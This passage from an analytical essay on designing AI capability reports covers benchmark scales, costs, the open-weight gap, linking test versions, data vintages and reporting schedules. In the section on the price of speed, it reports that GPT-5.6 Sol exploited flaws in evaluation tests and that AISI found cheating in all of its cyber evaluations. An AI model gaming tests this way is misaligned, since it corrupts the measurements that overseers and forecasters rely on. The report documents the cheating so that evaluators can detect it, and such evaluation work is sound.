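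DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics, but its overall score was 199 points lower. This is because, as the rows above show, it was far behind in cybersecurity, software engineering and abstract reasoning, and the mathematics test was too easy to separate any of the four models by much.

CAISI applies a simpler formula than the ECI's to individual tasks: σ(*θ* − *δ*), where *θ* is the model's capability and *δ* is the task's difficulty. The formula has no slope parameter, so a given gain in capability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. On CAISI's scale, gaining 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Lewis accepts that a scale of this type can have equal intervals if the tasks fit the formula, but those intervals are equal amounts of success at answering benchmark questions, which may not be equal amounts of anything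 else.

The factor of ten applies to the odds of solving a single task, so readers who apply it to a whole benchmark's score can overstate the gap between models. The 460 points between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro imply that GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high on any single task, but its odds on PortBench as a whole are only about 4.5 times as high. We would expect this difference when a benchmark mixes tasks that both models nearly always solve with tasks that both nearly always fail, since these tasks add little to the gap in total score.

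CAISI chose its equal weights openly and committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results. The ECI gives more weight to benchmarks that are more informative about general capability, which makes better use of the data but is harder to follow. Critics of a government report may suspect that officials picked the tests to suit a conclusion, so the open choice of equal weights is probably worth the loss of precision.

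CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) uses separate scales for overall and cyber scores. GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025 overall, but in cybersecurity it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. An official who saw only the overall result would have thought the model's cyber abilities were two months further behind than they were.

### Cost and the open-weight gap

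Reports should also give the cost of achieving each score, because a developer can often raise a score by letting the model work longer. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 62 on the Coding Agent Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026). The company also publishes the cost per task, which was $7.09 for Astra at its highest effort setting. If next year's model scores 62 at 70 cents a task, the index will show no progress, but the same budget will cover about ten times as many tasks. Such price drops are common. In *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October 2026, Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology has.

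CAISI compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, which makes the comparison fair but leaves out the money spent on failures. If a model costs $2 per attempt and succeeds half the time, it costs $4 per finished task, and a report can give both figures.

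The remaining item is the gap between closed models and open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It indicates how soon an ability now available only with a company's safeguards will be available without them. To measure the gap, a publisher finds the date when the best closed model first reached the open model's score and counts the months from that date. In the issue of 23 October, Mantell and Stewart put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

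Lewis's objection mostly doesn't apply to the gap in months, because the gap depends only on which model scores higher and when each was released. Stretching or squeezing parts of the scale would change neither. The gap is also fairly precise when progress is fast. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. The best American score rose by roughly 460 points in those eight months, or nearly 60 a month, so an error of 28 points in DeepSeek's score changes the gap by only about half a month.

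The choice of tests can change the gap much more. V4 Pro looked about as capable as models released eight months earlier on CAISI's tests, but only two months earlier on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported. CAISI's set included tests that developers couldn't train on, such as PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. A publisher should therefore calculate the gap twice, once with all its tests and once with only the private ones, and publish both results.

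## Replacing tests without breaking the series

A capability report that runs for several years has to replace its tests several times. Each replacement can make the series jump even when no model has changed, and a forecaster who mistakes the jump for progress will extrapolate from it.

A publisher can cause such a jump by introducing new tasks, running the old tasks in a new test setup, or re-estimating published scores. New tasks are the most familiar cause. Artificial Analysis combines about ten benchmarks into an Intelligence Index that runs from 0 to 100, and in January 2026 it replaced three of them with harder ones. GPT-5.2 scored 51 on the new version, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. It had apparently scored 73 on the previous version, according to Aigazine's *AI Model Index Shows Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Leading*. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis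 overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* explains that Artificial Analysis intended the drop because the old tests no longer separated the leading models. But a chart that joined the two versions would show the best AI's score falling by 22 points over the New Year.

### One model in two test setups

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it in one test setup and 70.3% in another.

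In the standard setup, every model gets the same plain interface and keeps only the notes it writes between moves. In the adapted setup, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves, and its developer's software condenses a long history instead of cutting off the oldest part.

The dispute over these setups began in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that its customers use the models with these settings on. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims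 GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, replied that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. It has since decided to publish results both with and without such settings, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model, 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | no comparable result |
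| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* gives the 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the setup, which is presumably the adapted one. No fixed correction can convert one column into the other, since the gap is about 48 points for Argon and less than 17 for Fable 5.2. The ranking also changes, with Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard setup but behind it in the adapted one.

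The *Results* page has a single column for ARC-AGI-3, which lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September. If we convert these scores to odds, as a capability index does, the odds rise about 24,000-fold in eight weeks. With the standard setup for both models, they rise about 20-fold, assuming ARC Prize didn't change that setup over the summer. Progress was very fast either way, but the larger figure includes the effect of a change in software, so a forecaster who extrapolated from it would overestimate the rate of progress.

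The standard setup is currently more useful for showing a trend, because the adapted scores are already near the maximum. But it may become less representative if developers increasingly train models to rely on retained reasoning. A report therefore needs a frozen setup to show the trend and an up-to-date one to show what the best models can do now. It also has to record the effort setting, because that can change the score substantially. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, while in the adapted setup it never scored below 96.7%.

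### Scores that change after publication

Re-estimation changes past results as well as current ones. METR fits its time horizons statistically, as its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out, so a change in the fitting can move them without any new runs. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the fitting that discourages extreme values. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less, according to 4o4 AI's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a summary of METR's note. A 20% cut is 0.32 doublings, or 1.3 months of progress at four months per doubling. Because the correction mainly affected recent models, it also made the trend slightly flatter.

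Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index also change as Epoch AI adds results and revises its methods. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 in September to 169 by early November, a difference equal to nearly two months of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

Scores can also change when the grader changes. Many benchmarks use an AI model to mark the answers, and the company behind that model may withdraw it. Artificial Analysis had to replace two graders in early 2026 for this reason. It replaced three more in August, in an update that raised scores slightly (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A publisher can avoid forced changes by grading with an open-weight model and keeping a copy. Artificial Analysis similarly chose an open-weight model to play the customer in a customer-service test, so that the same version would stay available.

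### Gaps in the public record

Repairing a break in the series requires models with results on both the old and new tests, and the public record has few of them. Fabricio Costa wanted to forecast when AI would reach certain milestones but found that public data couldn't support the forecast. Costa's *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* instead audits the data, covering 62 systems up to 12 August 2026. Costa had hoped to relate training compute to METR time horizon, but only seven systems have both figures.

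| | Closed systems | Open-weight systems |
|---|---|---|
| In the sample | 27 | 35 |
| With a compute estimate | 8 | 35 |
| With a METR time horizon | 26 | 0 |
| With both | 7 | 0 |

The sample has no compute estimate for 19 closed systems, including every closed 2026 release, which are the систems forecasters most need data on. Costa warns against treating the figures as missing at random, because disclosure depends on the developer and the year. A trend line fitted to the seven complete cases would mostly reflect which developers disclosed compute and when.

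The zero for open-weight systems may result from a change of tests. According to its update log, METR published time horizons in 2025 for several open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, all measured on version 1.0 of its suite. Costa used horizons from version 1.1, which apparently doesn't cover these models. If so, the change of version removed the only open-weight results that forecasters could have compared with compute.

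Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 (73%) come from METR's time-horizon programme, so a flaw in METR's tasks would affect all 52. The squared shares of the sources sum to 0.542, the same concentration as 1.85 sources of equal size. Only six of the 71 results come from peer-reviewed publications.

Costa acknowledges that the audit is one author's selected sample. It includes systems chosen partly because they had the records needed to compare compute with time horizons, which is bound to raise METR's share, so the 73% describes this sample rather than AI evaluation in general. Selection is less likely to explain the missing compute figures, since developers of closed models often don't disclose them.

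### What the slope of a link means

METR moved from version 1.0 to version 1.1 early in 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. Seven systems in the audit have a time horizon on both versions. Costa used them as anchors, meaning models measured under both an old and a new test, and fitted this line:

log₂(new horizon) = *α* + *β* · log₂(old horizon)

If the slope *β* is 1, the new suite multiplies every horizon by the same factor. This moves the whole chart up or down but leaves the doubling time the same, so a forecaster has to correct only the level. With any other slope, the new suite stretches or compresses the scale, which also changes the doubling time.

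Costa's estimate is 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. At that estimate, a model with twice another's horizon on version 1.0 has about 2.3 times the other's horizon on version 1.1. Progress that doubles the horizon every seven months on version 1.0 doubles it every 5.8 months on version 1.1, so three doublings take about 17 months instead of 21.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post by a forecaster, treated the update as confirmation that progress had sped up, from doubling every seven months to doubling about every 3.5 months since 2024. By Costa's slope, 3.5 months on version 1.1 corresponds to about 4.2 months on version 1.0, so the pace rose by a factor of about 1.7 rather than 2. The new tasks therefore explain part of the apparent speed-up but not most of it. METR's original report had already suggested, from the old tasks, that horizons might have been doubling every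 three to five months since 2024. The slope doesn't show which version is more accurate, because version 1.0 had few long tasks and may have understated the differences between strong models.

Seven anchors leave a lot of room for error. Dropping one system at a time gives slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. The method also treats the old horizons as exact, and since noise in them usually flattens the fitted line, the true slope may be steeper. Costa calculates that a distortion must be about 25% for a comparison of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a 10% distortion would take 31 common systems for METR's suites and 23 for another pair of tests in the audit, the multiple-choice exams MMLU and MMLU-Pro.

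Those numbers assume that the anchors are spread as widely as the present ones. Doubling the spread halves the error in a slope, so about ten anchors would then be enough for METR's suites. Ten well-chosen models are probably easier to find than 31 that happen to have both scores.

The relationship between the two exams also depends on the scale used. Costa compared six systems with scores on both and found a slope of 1.312 using raw percentages but 0.976 using log odds. The new exam therefore stretches the scale by nearly a third in the first case and hardly distorts it in the second. MMLU-Pro also has more answer options and requires more reasoning, so it may not measure quite the same ability, and Costa treats the comparison only as a stress test. A publisher should choose its scale before looking at the anchors' results, or it may be tempted to pick the one that makes the link look best.

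### Nine versions in eleven months

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists every version of the Intelligence Index since January 2024. Nine of them date from 2026.

| Version | Introduced in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | Three older tests out; tests of office work, factual knowledge and physics in |
| 4.1 | June | Three tests upgraded, one removed, more weight on agents |
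| 4.1.1 | August | New grading models |
| 4.2 | September | Two tests in, one out, new weights |
| 4.3 | September | Two tests replaced |
| 4.3.1 and 4.3.2 | September | New judges, then a new way of fitting ratings |
| 5.0 | October | Three tests in, four out, others upgraded, new weights |
| 5.0.1 | November | Physics test regraded |

Changing an index's weights is enough to change a model's score. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the weight of work by AI agents in its index from 25% to 34%. A model that scored 60 on agent work and 40 on everything else would have gone from 45 to 46.8.

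By November, none of the ten benchmarks in version 4.0 remained in its January form. Four had newer or harder successors in the index, and the other six had been removed. Because the two versions share no tests, January and November scores can only be compared through models that were scored on both.

Running one model on both the old and new tests isn't enough to convert old scores to the new scale. GPT-5.2's drop from 73 to 51 is consistent with subtracting 22 points from every score, but also with multiplying every score by 0.70. An older model that scored 40 on the old test would get 18 under the first rule and 28 under the second. Running a second model with an old score near 40 on the new test would show which rule is closer, and running several more would show whether either rule works.

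Artificial Analysis scores many models on each new version, so neighbouring versions should share plenty of models that can serve as anchors. Its version history lists the changes but gives no conversion between scales, so outsiders have to work one out, and they can do that only if they saved the earlier scores. Going from version 4.0 to 5.0.1 takes eight conversions. If each added an independent error of one point, the total error would be about 2.8 points.

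The versions can probably be joined, but the combined series would show how fast models improved at whatever Artificial Analysis thought worth testing at the time. Version 3.0 still tested school-competition mathematics and short programming puzzles, while version 5.0 gives much of its weight to long projects with thousands of files.

### Lessons from economic statistics

A long-running price index also has to replace what it measures, because people stop buying some products and start buying others. A statistical agency prices the old and new baskets of goods in the same period, then joins their growth rates, a method called chain-linking. If the old basket rises 4% in the first year and the new one rises 3% in the second, the index goes from 100 to 104 to 107.1. The two baskets don't have to cost the same, because the index uses only their growth rates.

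Time horizons can be chained in the same way, except that doublings are added, whereas price changes are multiplied. Suppose the best model gains two doublings in a year on the old suite, then 1.5 in six months on the new one. The chained gain is 3.5 doublings, even if the two suites give the same model different horizons. This assumes that a doubling means the same on both suites. If the slope is 1.206, so that each old doubling corresponds to 1.206 new ones, the second gain is only 1.24 old doublings and the total is 3.24. Chain-linking alone therefore corrects for one suite giving horizons that are longer by a constant factor, but not for a difference in what a doubling means.

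Agencies also tell users when to expect revisions. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis normally publishes three estimates of each quarter's economic growth, about a month apart, and revises earlier years on an annual schedule. Publishers of a capability report could re-estimate the whole series once a year, on a date they announce in advance, and correct errors as soon as they find them. METR's dated update log is a good start, but its entry for 3 March 2026 records the regularization mistake without giving the size of the effect, which is what a forecaster most needs to know.

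Another habit worth copying is archiving vintages, which are copies of a data series exactly as it stood on a given publication date. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps a public archive of them, so researchers can look up what anyone could have known about the economy on a particular day. There are few archives like this for AI. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* records the date of each copy of Artificial Analysis' scores, because both the tests and the results change.

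### Why backtests need vintages

A forecaster can check how far to trust a method by running a backtest, which means making a forecast as if from an earlier date and comparing it with what followed. The invented figures below show how a backtest can go wrong without vintages. In this example, a publisher first reported a time horizon of 5 hours for January 2026, then found a mistake and cut the estimate by 20%, the same size as METR's largest correction.

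| Date of measurement | Series as published in January 2026 | Series as it stands in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| July 2025 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| January 2026 | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| July 2026 | | 8 hours |

The forecaster assumes that the latest six months' growth will repeat. In today's revised series, the horizon doubled from 2 to 4 hours in the six months to January 2026, so this method predicts 8 hours for July 2026, which exactly matches the July value. But in January 2026 the forecaster would have seen growth from 2 to 5 hours and predicted 12.5 hours. That prediction would have been too high by 0.64 doublings, or nearly four months of progress at this series' pace. A backtest on the revised data would hide that error, and the forecaster would then publish an error range that was much too narrow.

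Publication delays can cause the same problem even when nobody revises anything. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, but METR didn't add its time horizon until 3 February 2026. A chart by release date places the model in November, so a backtest that uses today's file to forecast from December 2025 will include a result that nobody outside METR had seen by then.

Revisions also affect how to settle a forecast. A forecast that GPT-6 Astra would score at least 168 on the Epoch Capabilities Index was wrong by the September figure and right by the November one. Companies revise their figures too. OpenAI changed five published metrics after GPT-6's launch, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. A forecast should therefore state which figure will settle it, such as the first one published or the one on a fixed date.

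### A procedure for changing tests

The switch to a new test has to begin while the best models are still well within the old test's range, because scores at the old test's ceiling can't be used to link the two. For METR, only models with time horizons below about 16 hours can link the old suite to the one it introduced in November.

For at least two issues of the report, the publisher should run both the old and the new test on the same anchor models. About ten anchors are enough if they range from weak to strong and come from several developers. Each should score between about 10% and 90% on both tests. At least three or four should be open-weight, because companies withdraw closed models, while the publisher can keep its own copy of an open one. Costa also recommends retesting a fixed panel of open-weight models. At METR's pace, testing ten anchors one after another would take 10 to 20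 weeks, so it is easier to run both tests on each new model as it comes out.

If the tasks and the setup change together, evaluators should run the anchor models on both the old and new tasks in both the old and new setups. Otherwise nobody can tell which change moved the scores. In September, Artificial Analysis switched to Terminal-Bench 4.0, a new set of programming tasks, and changed the software that runs the agent at the same time.

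The report should print the old and new series in full for the whole overlap, each under its own version number. It can also add a line joining the two, labelled as an estimate, with the equation used to link them and an error range that includes the link's uncertainty. That uncertainty grows with distance from the anchors. If the slope has an error of 0.185, as in Costa's interval, the link adds about 0.55 doublings of uncertainty to the estimate for a model three doublings above the middle of the anchors, or roughly two months at four months per doubling.

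A change log should give the date and reason for each change, however small, and its effect on every anchor. For example, Artificial Analysis once raised the time limit for grading a programming test from 60 to 300 seconds because slow but correct programs had been counting as failures. Without a log entry, someone comparing scores from before and after the change would attribute the difference to the models.

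With each issue, the publisher should also release a data file that lists every score with the exact model, test version, setup, test date and publication date. Corrections should go into the next file, leaving the old ones unchanged. Keeping these files takes almost no effort, and they are very hard to reconstruct later.

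## Deciding how often to report

The data in a capability report begin to age at the cutoff, the last date from which the publisher accepts results. If the publisher needs *P* months after the cutoff to produce an issue and brings one out every *T* months, the data are *P* months old on publication day and *P* + *T* months old just before the next issue replaces them. Someone who opens the report on a random day in between finds data with an average age of

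*P* + *T*/2

If the frontier doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) in *L* months. The table applies this formula to five reporting schedules, using a doubling time of 3.6 months, the latest estimate for METR's time horizons.

| Schedule | Months to produce | Average age of data | Growth of the frontier since then | Age just before the next issue | Growth of the frontier since then |
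|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | 4 | 10 months | 6.9-fold | 16 months | 21.8-fold |
| Annual | 1 | 7 months | 3.8-fold | 13 months | 12.2-fold |
| Every six months | 4 | 7 months | 3.8-fold | 10 months | 6.9-fold |
| Quarterly | 1 | 2.5 months | 1.6-fold | 4 months | 2.2-fold |
| Monthly | 0.5 | 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.5 months | 1.3-fold |

If the frontier time horizon is now 40 hours, the latest figure in an annual report that takes four months to produce will be about 6 hours if we are halfway between issues, and less than 2 hours if the next issue is about to come out. Stanford's AI Index roughly follows this schedule, appearing each spring and mostly covering the previous calendar year. A quarterly report that takes a month to produce is never off by much more than a factor of two.

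Cutting production time from four months to one lowers the average age of an annual report's data to seven months. Publishing twice a year without working any faster has the same effect. In general, cutting a month from production lowers the average age as much as cutting two months from the interval between issues. Shortening production often takes less work, because the publisher already has the results. But some of that time is needed for checking and review, so the first delays to cut are those that don't improve the report, such as holding a finished report for a summit.

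### What extrapolating readers still miss

These factors apply when readers treat the published figure as current. If they instead extend the trend to the present, their estimate is off only by however much progress has departed from the trend.

Suppose progress becomes one and a half times as fast just after the cutoff, so that the doubling time falls from 3.6 months to 2.4. The extrapolation then falls short by

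*L* · (1/2.4 − 1/3.6) doublings

When the data is ten months old, the error is 1.4 doublings, or a factor of 2.6. At 16 months, it is a factor of 4.7. The quarterly report's data is 2.5 months old on average, which gives an error of a third of a doubling, or a factor of 1.3.

Departures this large have happened. METR's time horizons doubled every 212 days on average from 2019 to 2025, according to AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months*. Extending that trend from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours gives about six hours ten weeks later, but Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. The measurement was very uncertain, so some of that gap may be noise, but the best estimate was twice the extrapolated value after less than a quarter.

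The gains from publishing more often shrink quickly for readers who extrapolate. In the same example, going from quarterly to monthly reports saves about a fifth of a doubling on average. That is much less than the measurement uncertainty, since METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview spanned 2.7 doublings. A publisher that already reports quarterly would probably do better to spend money on harder tests than on more reports, although extra data points also help to detect acceleration.

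### How existing reports have aged

The International AI Safety Report changed its schedule after its first full edition, published in January 2025. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, and its lead writers, Clare and Prunkl, describe the progress made by that autumn in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, had risen from about 5% to about 25%, and the best score on FrontierMath from about 10% to about 25%. Reasoning models, whose implications were uncertain in January, were being used daily by millions of people.

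The field was moving too quickly for a single annual report, so the organisers added shorter "Key Updates" between the full editions. The first appeared on 15 October 2025 (AAP, *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). Another followed on 25 November, but AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* describes its subject as technical safeguards and risk management. Policymakers who relied on the series therefore waited about nine months for new capability figures, then less than four more for the next full edition, published on 3 February 2026 (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026).

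Even the new edition was soon out of date. The blog post *AI Safety* (2026) quotes its statement that AI agents could now "reliably" complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. "Reliably" probably meant an 80% success rate, since GPT-5's 80% time horizon was 25 minutes. Seventeen days after the edition was published, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart with an 80% horizon first estimated at just over an hour, about twice the edition's figure.

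Revising a report right up to publication keeps it current only for a short time. Benaich (2026) describes doing so for *The State of AI Report 2026*, a technology investor's annual review published on 8 October. He calls the frontier a three-way race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Sixteen days later, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was second on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, one of the two rankings Benaich had used. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* gives its score as 55, against 53 for the best models from OpenAI and Google. A reader in November would have wanted to know this, even though a two-point lead on one index doesn't prove that a fourth developer had caught up.

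A last-minute revision also can't update figures that others publish slowly. Benaich's figure for the share of Anthropic's model research led by Claude rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, so it could change a lot in two months.

Annual publication also makes it harder to replace tests that have become too easy. Benaich observes that models now approach the maximum score within months on benchmarks meant to challenge them for years, including those in his previous edition. An old test and its replacement should appear together in two consecutive issues. In an annual report, those issues are a year apart, and by the second one the old test may no longer separate the best models. A quarterly report can complete the overlap in three months.

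The UK's AISI appears not to have issued a second Frontier AI Trends Report. In late November 2026, the only one on its blog was still the first, published on 18 December 2025. The newest models in that report dated from October 2025, so its evidence was about 13 months old. At the pace METR has measured, AI time horizons grow by a factor of 12 in that time.

AISI has instead published evaluations of individual models and short studies of single trends. One of these, from July 2026, found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. These publications reach readers much sooner than a second edition would have, but readers who want a consistent record across cybersecurity, biology and autonomous behaviour have to compile it themselves.

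METR's time-horizon page had no fixed schedule. From March 2025 to May 2026, METR added models on 15 dates, on average a month apart, with a longest gap of ten weeks. An individual model could take longer than a month to appear. GPT-5.2, for example, was released in December 2025 and added on 4 February 2026. METR stopped adding models after 8 May because they had reached the limit of what its task suite could measure, a problem that no publication schedule could have fixed.

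Kinniment and colleagues ended this silence on 20 November with an update they labelled as the fourth quarter's. If METR keeps to quarterly updates, its readers will have fairly recent figures for public models. An update can still leave out a very new model, as this one did with Claude Fable 5.2, which had been out for only 11 days.

Epoch AI updates its capability index continuously. Its newsletter included a score for Claude Fable 5.2 two days after the model's release. But early scores change, as GPT-6 Astra's did. Continuous publication therefore suits a database with an archive of past versions better than a figure that officials will quote for a year.

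### Models in use before release

Even an instant report on public models would trail the frontier, because companies use new models internally before releasing them. If a company has used its best model for three months before releasing it, the average lag of a quarterly report rises from 2.5 months to 5.5, and the factor from 1.6 to 2.9. Internal use also matters apart from this lag. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now emerging earlier, during AI development.

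The public record rarely shows when internal use began, so most known gaps are minimums. METR received an early version of GPT-4.5 a week before its release in February 2025. METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, 13 days before the public launch on 9 July. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that OpenAI had first limited the model to trusted partners at the US government's request, to allow time for capability assessments. The longest of these gaps, more than three months, comes from the loss curve that Anthropic published in reply to OpenAI's. In early December, the curve included a model from August that was still unreleased.

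Evaluators can shorten the lag by examining internal models. METR did this three times in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) looked back at models as of 15 July, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covered more recent evidence.

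| What METR examined | State of affairs | Published in 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal models at four companies | 16 February to 16 March | 19 May | 9 weeks from the end of the period |
| Risk report on Anthropic's July models | 15 July | 5 November | 16 weeks |
| AI's effect on research at Anthropic | October | 5 November | 1 to 5 weeks |

Because of the 16-week delay, outsiders had only Anthropic's own August report on the July models for months before they could read an independent one. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. At their current pace, METR's time horizons double in 16 weeks, so an early warning that arrives that late is of limited use. However, METR published its October assessment on the same day as the delayed report, which gave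 readers a much more recent view.

A capability report should record both when a company began using a model internally and when it released the model. Otherwise a change in how long companies hold models back will look like a change in the pace of progress. Suppose a company starts using two models 3.6 months apart, and the second has twice the time horizon of the first. If the company releases the first after two months and the second after only one, the releases are 2.6 months apart, and progress charted by release date will look 38% faster than it was. If a government review instead holds the second model back for three months, the releases are 4.6 months apart, and progress will look 22% slower than it was.

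Cotra and Denain faced this problem with OpenAI's pretraining loss. They plotted the public models by release date. They marked an unreleased model with a hollow square and left it out of the fitted lines. This keeps the series consistent, but it means the break they found in February 2026 is dated by release. The training behind it must have happened earlier, and readers can't tell from the release dates how much earlier.

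Companies may not want to disclose when they began using a model that is still secret. They have less reason to object once the model is public, and the month alone would be enough for most forecasts. The report should also state which version evaluators tested, because the early GPT-4.5 that METR received was not the version OpenAI released.

### Calendar dates or triggers

A calendar report comes out on fixed dates whether or not anything has happened, so an issue with no new record is evidence of a pause in AI progress. When a publisher has no fixed dates, readers have to guess whether a gap between updates is due to a pause in progress or a limit of the tests. The gap in METR's chart between May and November 2026 was due to a limit of the tests.

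Fixed dates also give companies less control over what evaluators see. METR designed the Frontier Risk Report to recur periodically and to cover a whole company's internal models, independently of public releases. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes this approach as much more promising for assessing misalignment risks than the usual practice of assessing one model when it goes public. It also helps with forecasting, because if only releases triggered reports, a model that a company never released would go unreported, however capable it was.

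Reports triggered by a model release reach readers sooner. When AISI tests a model such as GPT-5.5 and publishes the result by itself, readers don't have to wait for the rest of an issue. But the evaluators' timetable then depends on when developers release their models.

A publisher can also report whenever progress crosses a threshold, such as a doubling of the frontier since the last issue. The schedule then adjusts to the pace of progress. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an issue would appear about every 3.6 months, and if progress became twice as fast, one would appear about every 1.8 months. At that faster pace, a quarterly report would leave about 1.7 doublings between issues.

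But the publisher needs a cheap, continuous indicator to know when the frontier has crossed the threshold. Epoch AI's index could serve as one. Five points on it are roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so the record of November 2026 would have triggered a new report. One noisy score shouldn't be enough, though, so the publisher could require a repeat test or agreement from a second measure before announcing anything. This would delay the announcement by some days but prevent most false alarms.

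Forecasters do respond to evidence that arrives off schedule. The AI Futures Project normally updates its forecasts each quarter, but it issued an extra update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic. The project's most bullish member had previously given a 50% chance that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. In the extra update, all the authors thought it likely to arrive during 2027. We don't yet know whether the new forecast is better, but if the evidence had been held for the next scheduled report, the forecasters would have received it weeks later.

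### The price of speed

Fast reporting can produce worse measurements. METR had one week with GPT-4.5, and its time-horizon tests now take at least one to two weeks. More time doesn't always solve the problem. METR began a time-horizon evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol but found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. The model had exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent software. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators have to check runs for cheating, and a deadline of a few days leaves them little time to do so.

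Short tests can also distort the trend. Evaluators usually cap how much compute an agent may use on a task, and AISI found that raising the cap changes both the measured ability and how fast frontier models appear to improve. A team in a hurry will be tempted to keep the cap low. If newer models benefit more from long runs, a low cap will make progress look slower than it is.

A testing team can also fall behind because of the number of models. Artificial Analysis counted four releases from Google DeepMind in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026. At two weeks per model, a team that tested them one at a time would need eight weeks for that developer alone.

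A publisher can save time by running a short set of tests on every release and the full suite only on models that might set a record. Suppose twelve notable models come out in a quarter and the full suite takes two weeks per model. Running it on all twelve would take a team 24 weeks, but a quarter has only 13. If four of the models get the full suite and the other eight get a two-day check, the total is a little over 11 weeks. AISI has also released a tool, optstop, that ends test runs once an estimate is precise enough.

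Hurried publication also makes errors more likely. Lifland and colleagues warned that their rapid update might contain modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. But fast publication can also limit the damage from mistakes. METR corrected its regularization mistake 11 days after it added Claude Opus 4.6. An annual report that copied METR's figure during those 11 days would have carried the error until its next edition.

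### A layered schedule

Most of these publishers already combine an infrequent publication with a more frequent one. The International AI Safety Report has its Key Updates, and Benaich writes a monthly newsletter. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two periodic exercises from 2026 alongside evaluations of single models, such as the Claude Opus 5.5 evaluation published on 22 September. A new capability report could plan its frequent and infrequent publications together from the start so that they share data and definitions.

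The fastest layer would be a public data file for forecasters who work directly with the numbers. The publisher would add each result as soon as it had checked the runs, and mark it as provisional until a second person had reviewed it. A delay of one to two weeks after a model's release seems achievable.

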